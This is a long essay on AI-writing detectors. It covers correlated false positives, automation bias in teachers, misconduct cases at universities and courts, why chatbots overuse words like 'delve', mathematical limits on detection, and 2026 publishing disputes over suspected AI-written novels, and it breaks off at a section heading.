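A detector's false flags probably aren't independent, because it flags an essay for how it reads, and a student's way of writing carries over from one essay to the next. At a university with 10,000 honest students who each write 40 essays, a 1% false positive rate produces about 4,000 false flags. If the errors were independent, they would be spread over some 3,300 students, most of whom would get only one. But if 2% of students write in a way that sets off the detector half of the time, and it never flags the rest, the average rate is still 1% and all 4,000 false flags go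 to the same 200 students, at about 20 each.

Most students are better off in the second case, but those whose honest work is often flagged are far worse off, because a second flag looks like confirmation. A panel that treated two flags as independent would multiply the odds of guilt by 95 twice and conclude that the student was almost certainly guilty. In the example, though, an honest student with one false flag has a 50% chance of another on the next essay, so the second flag should multiply the odds by only 0.95/0.5, or 1.9.

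Something like this seems to have happened to a student with autism who complained to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for students in England and Wales. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* reports that a detector had flagged one of the student's essays, and the university had accepted that the student wrote it without AI. Software then flagged another essay. The student argued that the earlier mistake suggested a bias against their writing style, and supplied notes and plans. A panel compared the essay with the student's other work, without sharing all of that evidence with the student, and gave it zero. The OIA upheld the complaint, mainly because the panel hadn't properly considered the student's points and evidence or given adequate reasons. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

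The earlier clearance showed that this student could set off a detector by writing normally, so the panel should have given the new flag less weight.

### The second look

Universities and detector companies usually answer worries about false positives by saying that a person makes the final decision. How much that helps depends on the person's likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which they flag machine writing divided by the rate at which they flag human writing. For the untrained readers tested by Russell and colleagues, the ratio was 56.7/51.7, or about 1.1. For the experienced readers, it was 92.7/4.0, or about 23, in the round also used to select them, and about 14 in later rounds.

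Admissions officers fall in between. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports an experiment in which staff read a roughly even mix of essays that GPTZero had classed as human or AI. Of the essays staff judged to be AI, 67.8% had the same label from GPTZero, which gives a ratio of about 2. Because the experiment treated GPTZero's labels as correct, that figure measures agreement with a detector as much as skill.

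The next table starts with a flagged essay that has a 49% chance of being machine-written and shows how a second reader's independent opinion would change that chance.

| Second reader | Likelihood ratio | If the reader says "machine" | If the reader says "human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained readers | 1.1 | 51% | 46% |
| German lecturers (thesis excerpts) | 1.6 | 60% | 39% |
| Admissions staff | 2.1 | 67% | 29% |
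| Experienced readers, later rounds | 14 | 93% | 13% |
| Experienced readers, first round | 23 | 96% | 7% |

If an untrained teacher reads the essay and agrees with the software, that agreement adds almost no evidence, though it looks like a second piece of evidence on a misconduct form.

Even the good readers' figures are too optimistic here, because a second reader judges only essays that the detector has already flagged. The relevant error rate is how often the reader suspects the human essays among them. That rate may be high, since detectors tend to wrongly flag predictable, evenly toned prose, and Russell's untrained readers attributed any neutral-sounding text to AI. Suppose an experienced reader suspects 4% of human essays in general but 50% of those the detector has wrongly flagged. The ratio falls from 23 to 1.9, and the reader's agreement raises the probability from 49% to only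 64%. Running the essay through another detector has the same problem, because two detectors that learned from similar texts can make the same mistake.

A teacher who has seen a detector's score may not judge the paper independently. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, had 214 university teachers mark the same Chinese course paper about online education. Each teacher first saw a report from an invented detector, which put the paper's AI content at either 7% or 87%. For half of the teachers in each group, the report also highlighted four sentences in red and suggested reviewing them. These sentences were ordinary and a bit formulaic, but had nothing wrong with them.

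| Report shown to the teacher | Average mark out of 100 | Perceived likelihood of AI authorship |
|---|---|---|
| 7%, no highlighting | 73.3 | 2.2 |
| 7%, red highlighting | 71.9 | 2.9 |
| 87%, no highlighting | 60.6 | 5.9 |
| 87%, red highlighting | 51.6 | 6.4 |

The paper's wording was the same throughout, but teachers gave it nearly 13 fewer marks when they saw the higher number, and almost 22 fewer when they also saw the highlighting. Teachers who saw 87% also rated its language and logic lower. A teacher who believes a machine did the thinking could defend a lower mark for originality, but a lower mark for logic is harder to justify when the text hasn't changed.

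The experiment used one paper, an invented report and two extreme scores, and only 16 of the teachers had ever used a detector. Du and colleagues also excluded 18 responses, partly for giving contradictory answers. That could have exaggerated the effect if some of those teachers had liked the paper while thinking AI wrote it, but 18 people out of 232 can't account for gaps this large. In practice, teachers know their students and would probably be swayed less.

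A larger experiment points the same way, though it concerns marking and not detection. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that already had a wrong mark of 5 out of 10, and told them that either a colleague or an AI system had given it. When the work deserved an 8, teachers' own marks were on average 22% further from 8 if they thought the 5 came from AI. The raw average gaps, 1.59 and 1.39 points, differ by about 14%. When the work deserved a 2, the label made no clear difference. A false flag is also an unduly harsh judgement by a machine, the kind of error these teachers corrected less fully.

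Du and colleagues suggest that teachers finish marking before they open the detection report. This would require no extra resources and would keep the score from influencing the mark. It wouldn't help if the software flags the same features the teacher dislikes, and it wouldn't protect students from suspicion that arises without software. The admissions staff had no detector scores, yet they gave lower ratings to essays they believed were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for measured quality and GPTZero's classification. An honest applicant whose essay sounds like a chatbot can therefore receive a lower rating without anyone making an accusation.

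### What schools did with the scores

More than 40% of American teachers of grades 6 to 12 used detectors in the 2024–25 school year, according to a poll cited in NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* in December 2025. The report's main case is a 17-year-old in Maryland whose teachers accused her of using AI on three assignments in two classes. One teacher sent her a screenshot showing a 30.76% probability that she had used AI to write about the music she listens to. She denied it and asked the teacher to try a different detector. The teacher didn't reply and lowered her grade.

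Read as a probability, a score of 30.76% means that a human probably wrote the assignment. GPTZero's chief executive told NPR that a score below 50% from his own company's detector also means the text is probably human. The school district had advised staff not to rely on detectors, and this teacher was using one independently. After meeting the girl's mother in November, the teacher no longer believed the accusation and reported never having seen the message asking for another detector. The girl now runs all her homework through several detectors and rewrites whatever they flag, which adds about half an hour to each assignment.

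*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that internal documents from Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university calls these figures "substantially overstated". It says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that around half of confirmed breaches involved AI.

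These numbers are hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only about 600 concerned anything else. That allows at most about 600 confirmed breaches without AI, and so at most about 600 with it, out of some 5,400 AI referrals. Either most of the AI referrals never led to a confirmed breach, or the documents overstate them, as the university maintains. The one-quarter dismissal rate is also not a false-positive rate, because some of those students may have cheated without leaving enough evidence, and some of the students who lost their cases may have been honest.

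The university also says it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. Emails and documents obtained by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, suggest that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone. When a paramedic student asked for more evidence, staff sent him his own essay without the detector's highlighting. Officers also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, with "results withheld" on her transcript while she applied for graduate jobs. She didn't get one, and thinks the transcript was part of the reason. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

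#### Newby v. Adelphi

An American court examined this kind of procedure in January 2026, in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026). According to the judgment, Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, had worked on an essay with a tutor from the university's support programme. Turnitin gave the essay a score of 100%. His professor reported him for using AI, and noted that Newby denied this but said he had used Grammarly. Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which reported a 0% chance that AI wrote it.

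The university's integrity officer found Newby responsible and sent him to a plagiarism workshop. The professor then emailed Newby that he had expected the officer's team to decide for itself, but that the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal.

The judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to expunge it. She held that the professor's email undermined the accusation, that the officer had ignored the two contrary detector results, that Newby hadn't had an adviser of his choice, and that an appeal to the person who had made the decision wasn't a real appeal. The ruling contains no finding that Newby didn't use AI, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported one. It also doesn't decide whether Turnitin's detector is reliable.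 New York courts consider only whether a private university acted rationally and followed its own rules. A university with a proper appeal and a fair hearing could probably still discipline a student partly on the basis of a detector score.

The OIA's *Casework note* similarly says that the university must prove the misconduct and that the student doesn't have to disprove it. It says panels should weigh a detector's report against other evidence, share all the evidence with the student, and consider whether disability or a second language might explain the writing. It doesn't tell universities to stop using detectors.

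### The case for detectors

The harm from missed cases is easy to overlook because most published complaints come from accused students. Students can't complain about a classmate's cheating if they never learn of it. The OIA acknowledges that its data can't show how much AI use universities fail to notice.

*Grade inflation much higher in 'AI-exposed' degrees* (Groves, 2026) describes a study by Igor Chirikov of marks awarded to more than 500,000 students at a large Texas university between 2018 and 2025. In courses whose written work AI could do, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points from its 2022 level, a 30% increase. If much of that rise comes from forbidden help, employers can now infer less from an honest student's A, and an honest B looks worse. The study can't show how much of the rise comes from forbidden help, since some teachers allow AI and some students may have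 learned more with it.

Applicants for admission compete more directly. In the master's programme, the arrival of ChatGPT improved the quality of applicants' essays, mostly in grammar, style and clarity. Applicants who obeyed the ban were competing with others whose essays ChatGPT had polished. They weren't necessarily at a disadvantage, because each AI-written essay was associated with a chance of admission about 1.5 percentage points lower than that of similar applicants. But the office didn't use detectors or enforce its ban systematically, so any penalty depended on whether a reader became suspicious. With a ratio of about 2, those readers would have penalised a fair number of applicants who had written their own essays.

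This seems to me the best argument for good detectors, and the critics tend to skip it. Removing the software doesn't remove the suspicion.

Without detectors, teachers would still judge essays by eye, and untrained readers are far worse at this than the best commercial detectors. A good detector can also clear students. If a detector catches 95% of machine text and doesn't flag an essay that a teacher thought 20% likely to be AI-written, that probability falls to about 1%.

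*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* argues for responsible use of AI over bans, and for a policy that the whole institution agrees on instead of one that each instructor improvises. The Maryland case shows what can happen when instructors improvise. John Grady, a high school teacher near Cleveland, described a more careful routine to NPR. He runs every essay through GPTZero and looks further only if the score is above 50%. He then checks the revision history and talks to students who made few edits and spent hardly any time writing. He estimates that about 75% admit to using AI, and those who do have to rewrite the essay for less credit.

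Grady's second look uses a different kind of evidence, so it is less likely to repeat the detector's mistakes than rereading the same text would be. But the 75% is one teacher's recollection, and it doesn't cover what happened with the other 25%. A few students may also confess falsely because rewriting is easier than arguing.

### Oral questions and supervised writing

Schnell's preferred remedy is to collect better evidence. If human and machine texts are equally common, the lowest average error that any judge of a finished text can achieve is

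lowest error = ½(1 − V)

where V measures how far apart the two kinds of text are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Better software can approach this limit but can't beat it, because the essay is finished and V is fixed. An examiner who talks to the student can choose questions that make V larger. She can ask why the student picked an example, change an assumption and see whether the argument survives, or go back to an answer that sounded odd. The freedom to follow up can't make the best possible set of questions less informative, since she could always ignore the answers and stick to a fixed list.

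Oral questioning mostly tests whether a student understands the essay, not whether she wrote it, since she can study a chatbot's essay until she can defend it. For many teachers that would be good enough, as understanding was the purpose of the assignment. Nobody seems to have measured the false-positive rate of these interviews, but they may wrongly implicate some of the same students as detectors do, because someone who writes plain English because it is a second language may also speak it haltingly under pressure.

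In a case described in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a university questioned an international student in person because of a Turnitin score. The panel later reported that the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase. According to the transcript, the student had said only that they used Google to find synonyms, because English wasn't their first language. The supposed admission would have been hard to challenge without the transcript. The university also never asked for drafts or notes, though it had committed to this in its procedures. The OIA partly upheld the complaint but accepted a separate finding that another person had given the student too much help. It also advises examiners to allow for the time since the student wrote the work.

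Teachers can instead have students write under supervision, but a gap between that writing and a take-home essay can have innocent explanations. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) considers a disputed set of exam scores at Brown University, and concludes that the answer depends on factors such as how many points a take-home format adds, how many anxiety takes away, and how much harder the final exam was. The scores alone can be a reason to suspect unauthorized AI use, but they can't confirm it or rule it out.

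Supervised work is more useful as the basis for the grade, because then nobody has to prove how a take-home essay was written. The University of Sydney has a "two-lane" system that permits AI in certain assessments. Reagle's strict policy in 2025–26 reduced flags to 6%, but an unprecedented number of students dropped the courses in the first week, and those who stayed gave the lowest teaching evaluations since at least 2019. Reagle calls the arrangement untenable and plans to replace well-written reading responses with in-class quizzes and brief questions or insights from the reading. Reagle finds this move from writing towards testing painful.

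## How models and people come to write alike

Most writing is done without supervision, so its authorship can be questioned, and an honest person can come under suspicion just for writing the way a chatbot does. In April 2024 the American investor Paul Graham posted that someone had emailed him about a new project and that he then noticed the word "delve". He said he disliked the word, but his point was that it showed ChatGPT had written the text.

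The post drew more than 17 million views and a lot of anger. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) collects some of the replies. One person explained that people who grow up where English isn't spoken often learn it from writing, so they use bookish words. Others said that Nigerian schools had taught these words long before AI, and that foreign students already had to convince professors they weren't cheating. Pulse Nigeria quoted the Nigerian author Elnathan John, who said "Habibi, come to Nigeria" to anyone who thought nobody says "delve" in real life.

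In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, the Kenyan writer Marcus Olang' argues that ChatGPT writes like Kenyans because it learned from the same formal English that the British Empire left in Kenyan schools. Kenyan children of Olang's generation spent years preparing for a 40-minute composition exam that helped decide which secondary school they went to. Teachers drilled them in "wow words" to replace plain ones such as "walked", and rewarded linking phrases, balanced sentences and a conclusion that returned to the opening proverb. Olang' was later asked to rewrite a proposal that had taken days, with "a more human touch", because it sounded a little like ChatGPT.

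Olang' is right that readers mistake formal writing for machine writing, as the experiments on readers' cues showed. But the one time a leading detector was tested on African writing, it made no errors in 150 articles. The source of ChatGPT's style is harder to establish.

### What one word is worth

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, counted words in 26.7 million biomedical abstracts from PubMed. They found 21 words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason (which ruled out "omicron"), and that ChatGPT used more often than scientists did when it wrote abstracts for the same papers. The table gives the rates per million words for a few of them.

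| Word | Scientists, 2020 | All abstracts, 2024 | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.6 | 8.5 | 19 | 18 |
| delves | 0.2 | 14 | 183 | 23 |
| underscores | 4.5 | 45 | 60 | 1,049 |
| intricate | 6.2 | 44 | 163 | 316 |

Graham's suspicion of "delve" was reasonable for abstracts like these. ChatGPT-3.5 used the word about 34 times as often as scientists did in 2020, so its likelihood ratio in favor of machine writing was roughly 34. But that ratio applies only to one model and one kind of text. If the person who emailed Graham had grown up using "delve" ten times as often as those scientists, the ratio for that person would be about 3.

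Checking for a single word would also miss nearly all machine-written abstracts. Even "delves", the word ChatGPT-3.5 overused most, would appear in only about 4% of that model's 200-word abstracts. The overused words also differ between models. GPT-4o mini used "delves" an eighth as often as ChatGPT-3.5, but "underscores" 17 times as often. Juzek and Ward gave the two models slightly different instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

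### From edited prose to a chatbot's style

A company builds a chatbot in two stages. It first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it edited prose from books, newspapers and encyclopedias. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. The company then turns it into an instruction-tuned model by training it to follow instructions, using sample conversations and the judgements of paid raters, who compare answers and choose the better one.

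If the first stage explained ChatGPT's vocabulary, the words it overuses should be about as common in its training text as in its answers. Companies keep their training text secret, but Juzek and Ward checked some likely sources. "Delves" appeared about 3 times per million words in preprint abstracts, 0.8 times in a collection of mostly news, and 0.5 times in Wikipedia, compared with 183 times for ChatGPT-3.5.

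In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models, some base and some instruction-tuned, the first 500 words of thousands of human texts, from fiction to podcast transcripts, and asked for 500 more in the same style. They compared each continuation with what the person had written next. Base versions of Meta's Llama 3 used most grammatical features about as often as people did, but the instruction-tuned models didn't. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often as people, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "reduction", 2.1 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its continuations.

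So Olang's explanation is probably only partly right. Training on formal English lets a model write it, but the later training seems to make a dense, noun-heavy style the default, even when the model is continuing a television script. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) supports this, since a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style among the models it tested in English.

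Newer models still have these habits. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models on five kinds of text, including conversation and academic writing, and found most of the same habits almost everywhere. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models from 2025 wrote news with a narrower range of words and sentence structures than older models did, while human news writing stayed as varied as before. By default, then, models have been moving away from human news writing, but Epoch AI's detector audit showed how much closer to human writing they can come when given five samples to imitate.

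Tuning doesn't always strengthen a habit. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), a base version of Llama 3.1 produced four em dashes in about 8,200 words, and the tuned version produced none in 9,200. Four dashes are too few to prove much, but the difference fits the idea that each company's tuning produces its own habits.

A model can overuse a few constructions and still resemble most writers overall. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) compared the grammar of 12 *New York Times* writers with that of several models, and found that the writers differed more from one another than they typically did from a model. This suggests that a model's grammar is a kind of average of everyone's. If so, a reader who goes by general impression will find many journalists more like the model than like their colleagues. A detector can do better by using the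 few features where the model departs from the average.

### Whether the raters' English explains "delve"

Companies often hire their raters in Africa and Asia. In April 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* that models got "delve" from these raters, since the word was much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. He called it "the final indignity" that African English would now sound like AI. Ugwuanyi takes the phrase to mean that sounding African is undesirable, though Hern seems to have felt sorry for the workers.

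The available word counts don't support Hern's claim, but it is more untested than refuted. Ugwuanyi looked up "delve into" in a large collection of online news and found it most often in countries such as Malaysia and India, and less often in Nigeria and Ghana. Juzek and Ward found no variety of English in which the words ChatGPT uses unusually often were especially common. But neither check covers business English, which is what Hern wrote about. Juzek and Ward's collection also has only about a million words for most countries, enough to contain "delve" perhaps once or twice.

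There is better evidence that raters' preferences of some kind play a part. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had a base and a tuned version of Llama 3.2 continue nearly 10,000 abstracts. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, and the base version 0.6 times. They then imitated the rating process with 400 people from countries such as Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines, 90% of them from Africa. Participants compared pairs of abstracts on the same subject, one with many of the words that tuning had made more common and one with few, and chose the one with many 52.4% of the time.

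Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their own figures suggest the evidence is weaker. Their test treats 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave about 19 of them. Their other analysis accounts for these repeated ratings, but it tests whether the preference differs from zero rather than from 50%, which would be an even split. Its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only one and a half standard errors above an even split. If people had no preference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight.

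The experiment also couldn't show that dialect matters, because it had no British or American raters for comparison. Juzek and Ward say that nobody has substantiated the link. They suggest that raters may be young and favour words that were already spreading, or may be skimming unfamiliar text and treating impressive words as a sign of quality. Skimming is still a guess, but it seems the most likely of these explanations because it would also explain why models from several companies favour the same words.

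Raters may since have turned against the best-known words. In an earlier experiment by Juzek and Ward, 201 participants in India tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. In the later experiment, participants chose versions containing "nuanced" only 46.6% of the time. If companies' raters react the same way, their ratings will help remove words known as signs of AI from the next model.

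### Using a model and absorbing its habits

A scientist may paste a paragraph polished by ChatGPT into her paper. Her colleague may have read so many abstracts polished this way that he now writes "underscores" himself. Both papers contain the word, but if both were flagged as machine writing, only the colleague's would be a false positive in the strict sense. Most studies of changing vocabulary can't distinguish the two cases.

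The best-known estimate, by Dmitry Kobak and colleagues, is that people used a language model on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts of 2024, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports. They based it on excess vocabulary. Suppose earlier trends predict that 20% of abstracts will contain at least one word from a list, and 33.5% do. The extra 13.5 percentage points are a minimum for model use, because people may have used a model on other abstracts without any of the listed words being added.

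The minimum estimate of model use holds only if people weren't adopting the words on their own. Every scientist who types "underscores" unaided adds to the excess and makes model use look more common than it is. Almost all of Juzek and Ward's 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Still, "delves" became nearly 70 times as common in four years, and it seems unlikely that habit alone could spread so fast. In news, Ugwuanyi found that "delve into" appeared about 1.5 to 1.7 times per million words every year from 2018 to 2022, and 4.7 times in 2023.

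Speech is better evidence than writing of what people have absorbed from chatbots, since few people consult one while speaking. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which the use of words such as "delve" and "meticulous" rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release. The researchers compared the actual trend with an estimate of the trend without ChatGPT, and attributed the rise to ChatGPT.

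But speakers often read academic talks from a script, which a model may have written. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) therefore used 22 million words of unscripted conversation from podcasts, and also found speakers moving towards the models' vocabulary. This is the clearest sign that some people have absorbed that vocabulary. A plausible mechanism is that people tend to adopt the vocabulary of whoever they are talking to, and do so more when they think it is a computer.

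A few borrowed words don't make anyone's writing look machine-made overall. Nobody knows how much people have borrowed from models in their prose, and detector audits can't show it, because auditors mostly use writing from before ChatGPT to be sure that a person wrote it. If people have since started to write more like models, detectors could wrongly flag more new writing while audits still found almost no false positives.

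#### What happens to the text of people who use a model

Experiments on AI assistance show a stronger effect, but in text that is no longer purely human. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot. Participants who let it write much of the essay were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral on the question, and more of them felt that the result wasn't in their own voice. Access to the chatbot was random, but participants chose how heavily to use it, so people without a strong opinion may have left more of the writing to it.

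Their second experiment avoids this problem. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021 and then revised using an expert's comments. The researchers had three recent models revise the same drafts using the same comments. They then converted each version into numbers that represent its meaning and plotted them on a map. The students' revisions were small and went in various directions, while the models' were larger and all went roughly the same way, into an area of the map that contained no human essays. This happened even when the researchers asked the models for minimal edits.

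Such edits can change the opinion a person appears to hold. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the drawbacks, so America perhaps wasn't ready. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct grammar, wrote that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits. Automatic checks of meaning may miss a reversal like this. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) had models polish 2,000 Reddit posts and research papers, and 87% of its similarity scores were above 0.95, where 1 indicates identical meaning. But a sentence and its opposite can also score high because they use nearly the same words.

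Abdulhai and colleagues also cite work by Agarwal and colleagues showing that AI help pulls writing from different cultures towards Western norms. People who use models are therefore coming to write alike. But if the models' edits produce a style that no unaided writer uses, this convergence makes assisted writing easier to recognise, which would help explain why detectors flag so many lightly polished abstracts. It does less harm to people who write everything themselves, unless they start to copy the style of what they read.

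### Writing to avoid suspicion

Some people have changed their style for fear of being accused, like the ghostwriter who gave up em dashes and the Maryland student who rewrites whatever a detector flags. This may protect them, but it can make people who keep writing as they did look more suspicious. Suppose that 60% of machine essays and 30% of human essays contain an em dash, so that a dash has a likelihood ratio of 2. If half of the people who use dashes give them up, the human share falls to 15% and the ratio rises to 4. A dash is then twice as strong a sign of machine writing, even though the machines haven't changed. Suspicion of people who use dashes eases only when models drop them too, and readers then start looking for another sign.

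There is very little evidence on whether people can change their style to avoid being mistaken for a machine. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write short opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot available, and warned 12 of them that a detector would analyse the result. 251 judges then read pairs, one piece by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one they thought a person had written. They chose the warned writer's piece in 54% of 1,999 comparisons.

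That doesn't show the warned writers had learned to sound human. Most people in both groups pasted in the chatbot's text almost unchanged. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges picked that person's two pieces 72% and 76% of the time. Without this writer, the overall figure falls to about 52%, which wouldn't be statistically significant even if all 1,999 comparisons remained. Tabach's test also treats the comparisons as independent, although they all involve the same 41 pieces. Tabach reports that several warned writers, but no unwarned ones, abandoned the chatbot. The warning therefore most likely led a few people to do their own writing, which judges noticed.

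The experiment also provides little evidence about Olang's situation. The writers in it had help from a machine and perhaps a reason to hide it, while Olang' would have to unlearn a way of writing that took years to acquire.

### How overlap limits detection

The lowest possible error for a judge of finished text depends on V, the distance between human and machine writing. To define V exactly, imagine listing every possible essay. Let P_A(x) be the probability that a machine produces essay x, and P_H(x) the probability that a person does. The total variation distance between the two kinds of writing is

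V = ½ Σ |P_A(x) − P_H(x)|

where the sum covers every essay on the list.

V also limits how many machine texts a detector can catch at a given false-positive rate. A detector in effect picks out some of the essays on the list and flags them. Its true-positive rate T is the sum of P_A(x) over the flagged essays, and its false-positive rate F is the sum of P_H(x) over the same essays, so

T − F = Σ [P_A(x) − P_H(x)], summed over the flagged essays.

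This difference is largest if the detector flags exactly those essays that a machine is more likely to write than a person. Since each set of probabilities adds up to 1, the machine's total surplus on those essays must equal its total shortfall on the rest. The surplus is therefore half the sum of all the absolute differences, which is V. No detector can do better, so

T ≤ F + V

At a distance of 0.5, a detector that catches 90% of machine text must flag at least 40% of human text. It may have to flag more, as in this invented example with only three kinds of essay.

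| Kind of essay | Share of human essays | Share of machine essays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose and personal | 50% | 10% | −40 points |
| Plain | 40% | 30% | −10 points |
| Formal and polished | 10% | 60% | +50 points |

The distance here is 0.5. A detector that flags only the formal essays catches 60% of machine text and wrongly flags 10% of human text, which is the most the limit allows. To catch 90% of machine text, it must also flag the plain essays, and it then wrongly flags half of all human essays.

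The limit is less alarming for a school that first caps its false-positive rate. At a distance of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector could still catch up to 51% of machine text, and at that ceiling it would flag machine text 51 times as often as human text. For such a school, overlap mostly leads to missed cases. Many honest writers are wrongly flagged when an institution insists on catching nearly all machine text regardless of the overlap.

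### Whether the gap is closing

Schnell summarises a disagreement about what this mathematics implies. Sadasivan and colleagues connected the best possible detection to total variation, V, and showed that paraphrasing machine text can make it much harder to detect. The pessimistic reading is that V will shrink towards zero as models imitate people better, and no detector will do better than chance. Chakraborty and colleagues replied that as long as any difference remains, a longer text or several texts by the same author can reveal it.

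Existing detectors show that the gap is still wide for many kinds of writing. Since T − F can't exceed V, any detector's measured T − F is a minimum for V, apart from sampling error. In Epoch AI's audit, Pangram caught 90% of the style imitations and flagged no human text, so V was at least about 0.9 for those 500-word passages. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's imitations of scientific prose, where Pangram missed 16 of 33, the minimum is only about 0.5. V could be larger in both cases, because a better detector might find differences that Pangram misses.

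The comparison of base and tuned models gives similar minimums for V. When human and machine texts are equally common, T − F is twice the accuracy minus 1. Reinhart and colleagues used grammar and similar features to tell tuned models from people with 93% to 98% accuracy, so V is at least 0.86. One of their simpler methods was about 75% accurate on the base models, which gives a minimum of 0.5, though a more flexible method did better. Much of what makes chatbots easy to detect therefore comes from how companies tune them, and a company that wanted its model to pass as human could presumably tune it differently.

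But a low score doesn't prove that V is small. When Reinhart and colleagues tested their classifiers on research abstracts, a kind of text absent from the training data, those trained on the base models' output fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The human and machine abstracts may have differed in ways the classifiers hadn't learned to use.

To illustrate Chakraborty's point about length, suppose a detector classifies a text one passage at a time, flagging 75% of machine passages and 25% of human ones. It labels the whole text machine-written if it flags more than half of the passages. If its errors on different passages are independent, it is much more accurate on longer texts. The last column applies the same rule to a person whose formal style sets off the detector in 60% of passages.

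| Passages in the text | Machine texts flagged | Texts by typical writers flagged | Texts by the formal writer flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 60% |
| 5 | 90% | 10% | 68% |
| 11 | 97% | 3% | 75% |
| 21 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 83% |

A longer text almost removes the risk of a false positive for most people, but it raises the risk for the formal writer, because each new passage repeats the same misleading evidence. Schnell explains that one value of V can't describe everyone, because a schoolchild in an exam, a mathematician proving a lemma and a scientist writing in a second language don't draw their sentences from the same distribution. The gap a detector relies on may be huge for the average writer and almost zero for someone who learned English the way Olang' did. A better detector might still distinguish that person's writing from a chatbot's.

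## The publishing disputes of 2026

A university can make students write in a supervised room, but a publisher can't supervise a novel that takes years to write, so it has to rely on the finished text and what the author says about it. In 2026, at least four novelists lost a publisher or an agent after someone suspected that a machine had written part of their work. Three of them wrote in English. Jerry Falade and Kathryn O'Connor Mertens deny using AI to write their books, and Mia Ballard says someone else used it on hers. There isn't enough public evidence to tell who is right, so none of these three cases is an established false positive.

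### Shy Girl

In February 2025, Ballard self-published *Shy Girl*, a horror novel about a woman whose captor forces her to live as his pet. Hachette then bought it from her without going through an agent. Its British arm published the book that November, and its Orbit imprint planned an American edition for spring 2026.

Readers were the first to suspect that the book was AI-generated. *I Had the Literary Scoop of the Year* (McIlroy, 2026) reports that accusations appeared online five or six months before Hachette announced it. In January 2026 a YouTube reviewer spent two hours and forty minutes on its repetitive phrasing and questionable similes, and more than a million people watched. McIlroy, a publishing consultant, heard about the accusations from an account executive at Pangram and sent the company the text. Pangram reported that 78.4% of it was AI-generated. Originality.ai and GPTZero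 supported that result, and McIlroy took the story to the *New York Times*.

Hachette cancelled the American edition a day after the *Times* presented its evidence, as The Washington Times (2026) reports. It also stopped selling the British edition, which had sold about 1,800 copies. Hachette says that work must be original to the author and that authors must tell the company about AI use, according to Pajiba's *Publisher Hachette Cancels Horror Novel Shy Girl Over Suspected AI Use*. The company called its analysis lengthy and thorough, so it had probably started before the *Times* presented its evidence. McIlroy finds it hard to believe that no one at Hachette knew about the online accusations.

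Ballard told the *Times* that she wrote the book and that someone who edited the self-published version had used AI. Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) describes this person as a friend who used AI without her knowledge, while Futurism describes an editor she had hired. Ballard said she couldn't give details because she was pursuing legal action. She wrote that her name was ruined "for something I didn't even personally do".

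If Ballard's account is true, the detectors may have been right about the text, but the public blamed the wrong person. Pangram's percentage is a share of the text, so 78.4% could mean that a model drafted most of the novel, or that an editor had a model rewrite most of it. Two more detectors can't help determine which happened, because they examine the same finished sentences.

Pangram also had a commercial interest in the story, since one of its staff pointed McIlroy towards the book. That doesn't make the score wrong, and two competitors agreed with it. McIlroy still thinks that publishers should treat such reports as guidance and start by presuming innocence. He also thinks Hachette could have published the book with a clear advisory and let readers judge.

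### Jerry Falade's crime novel

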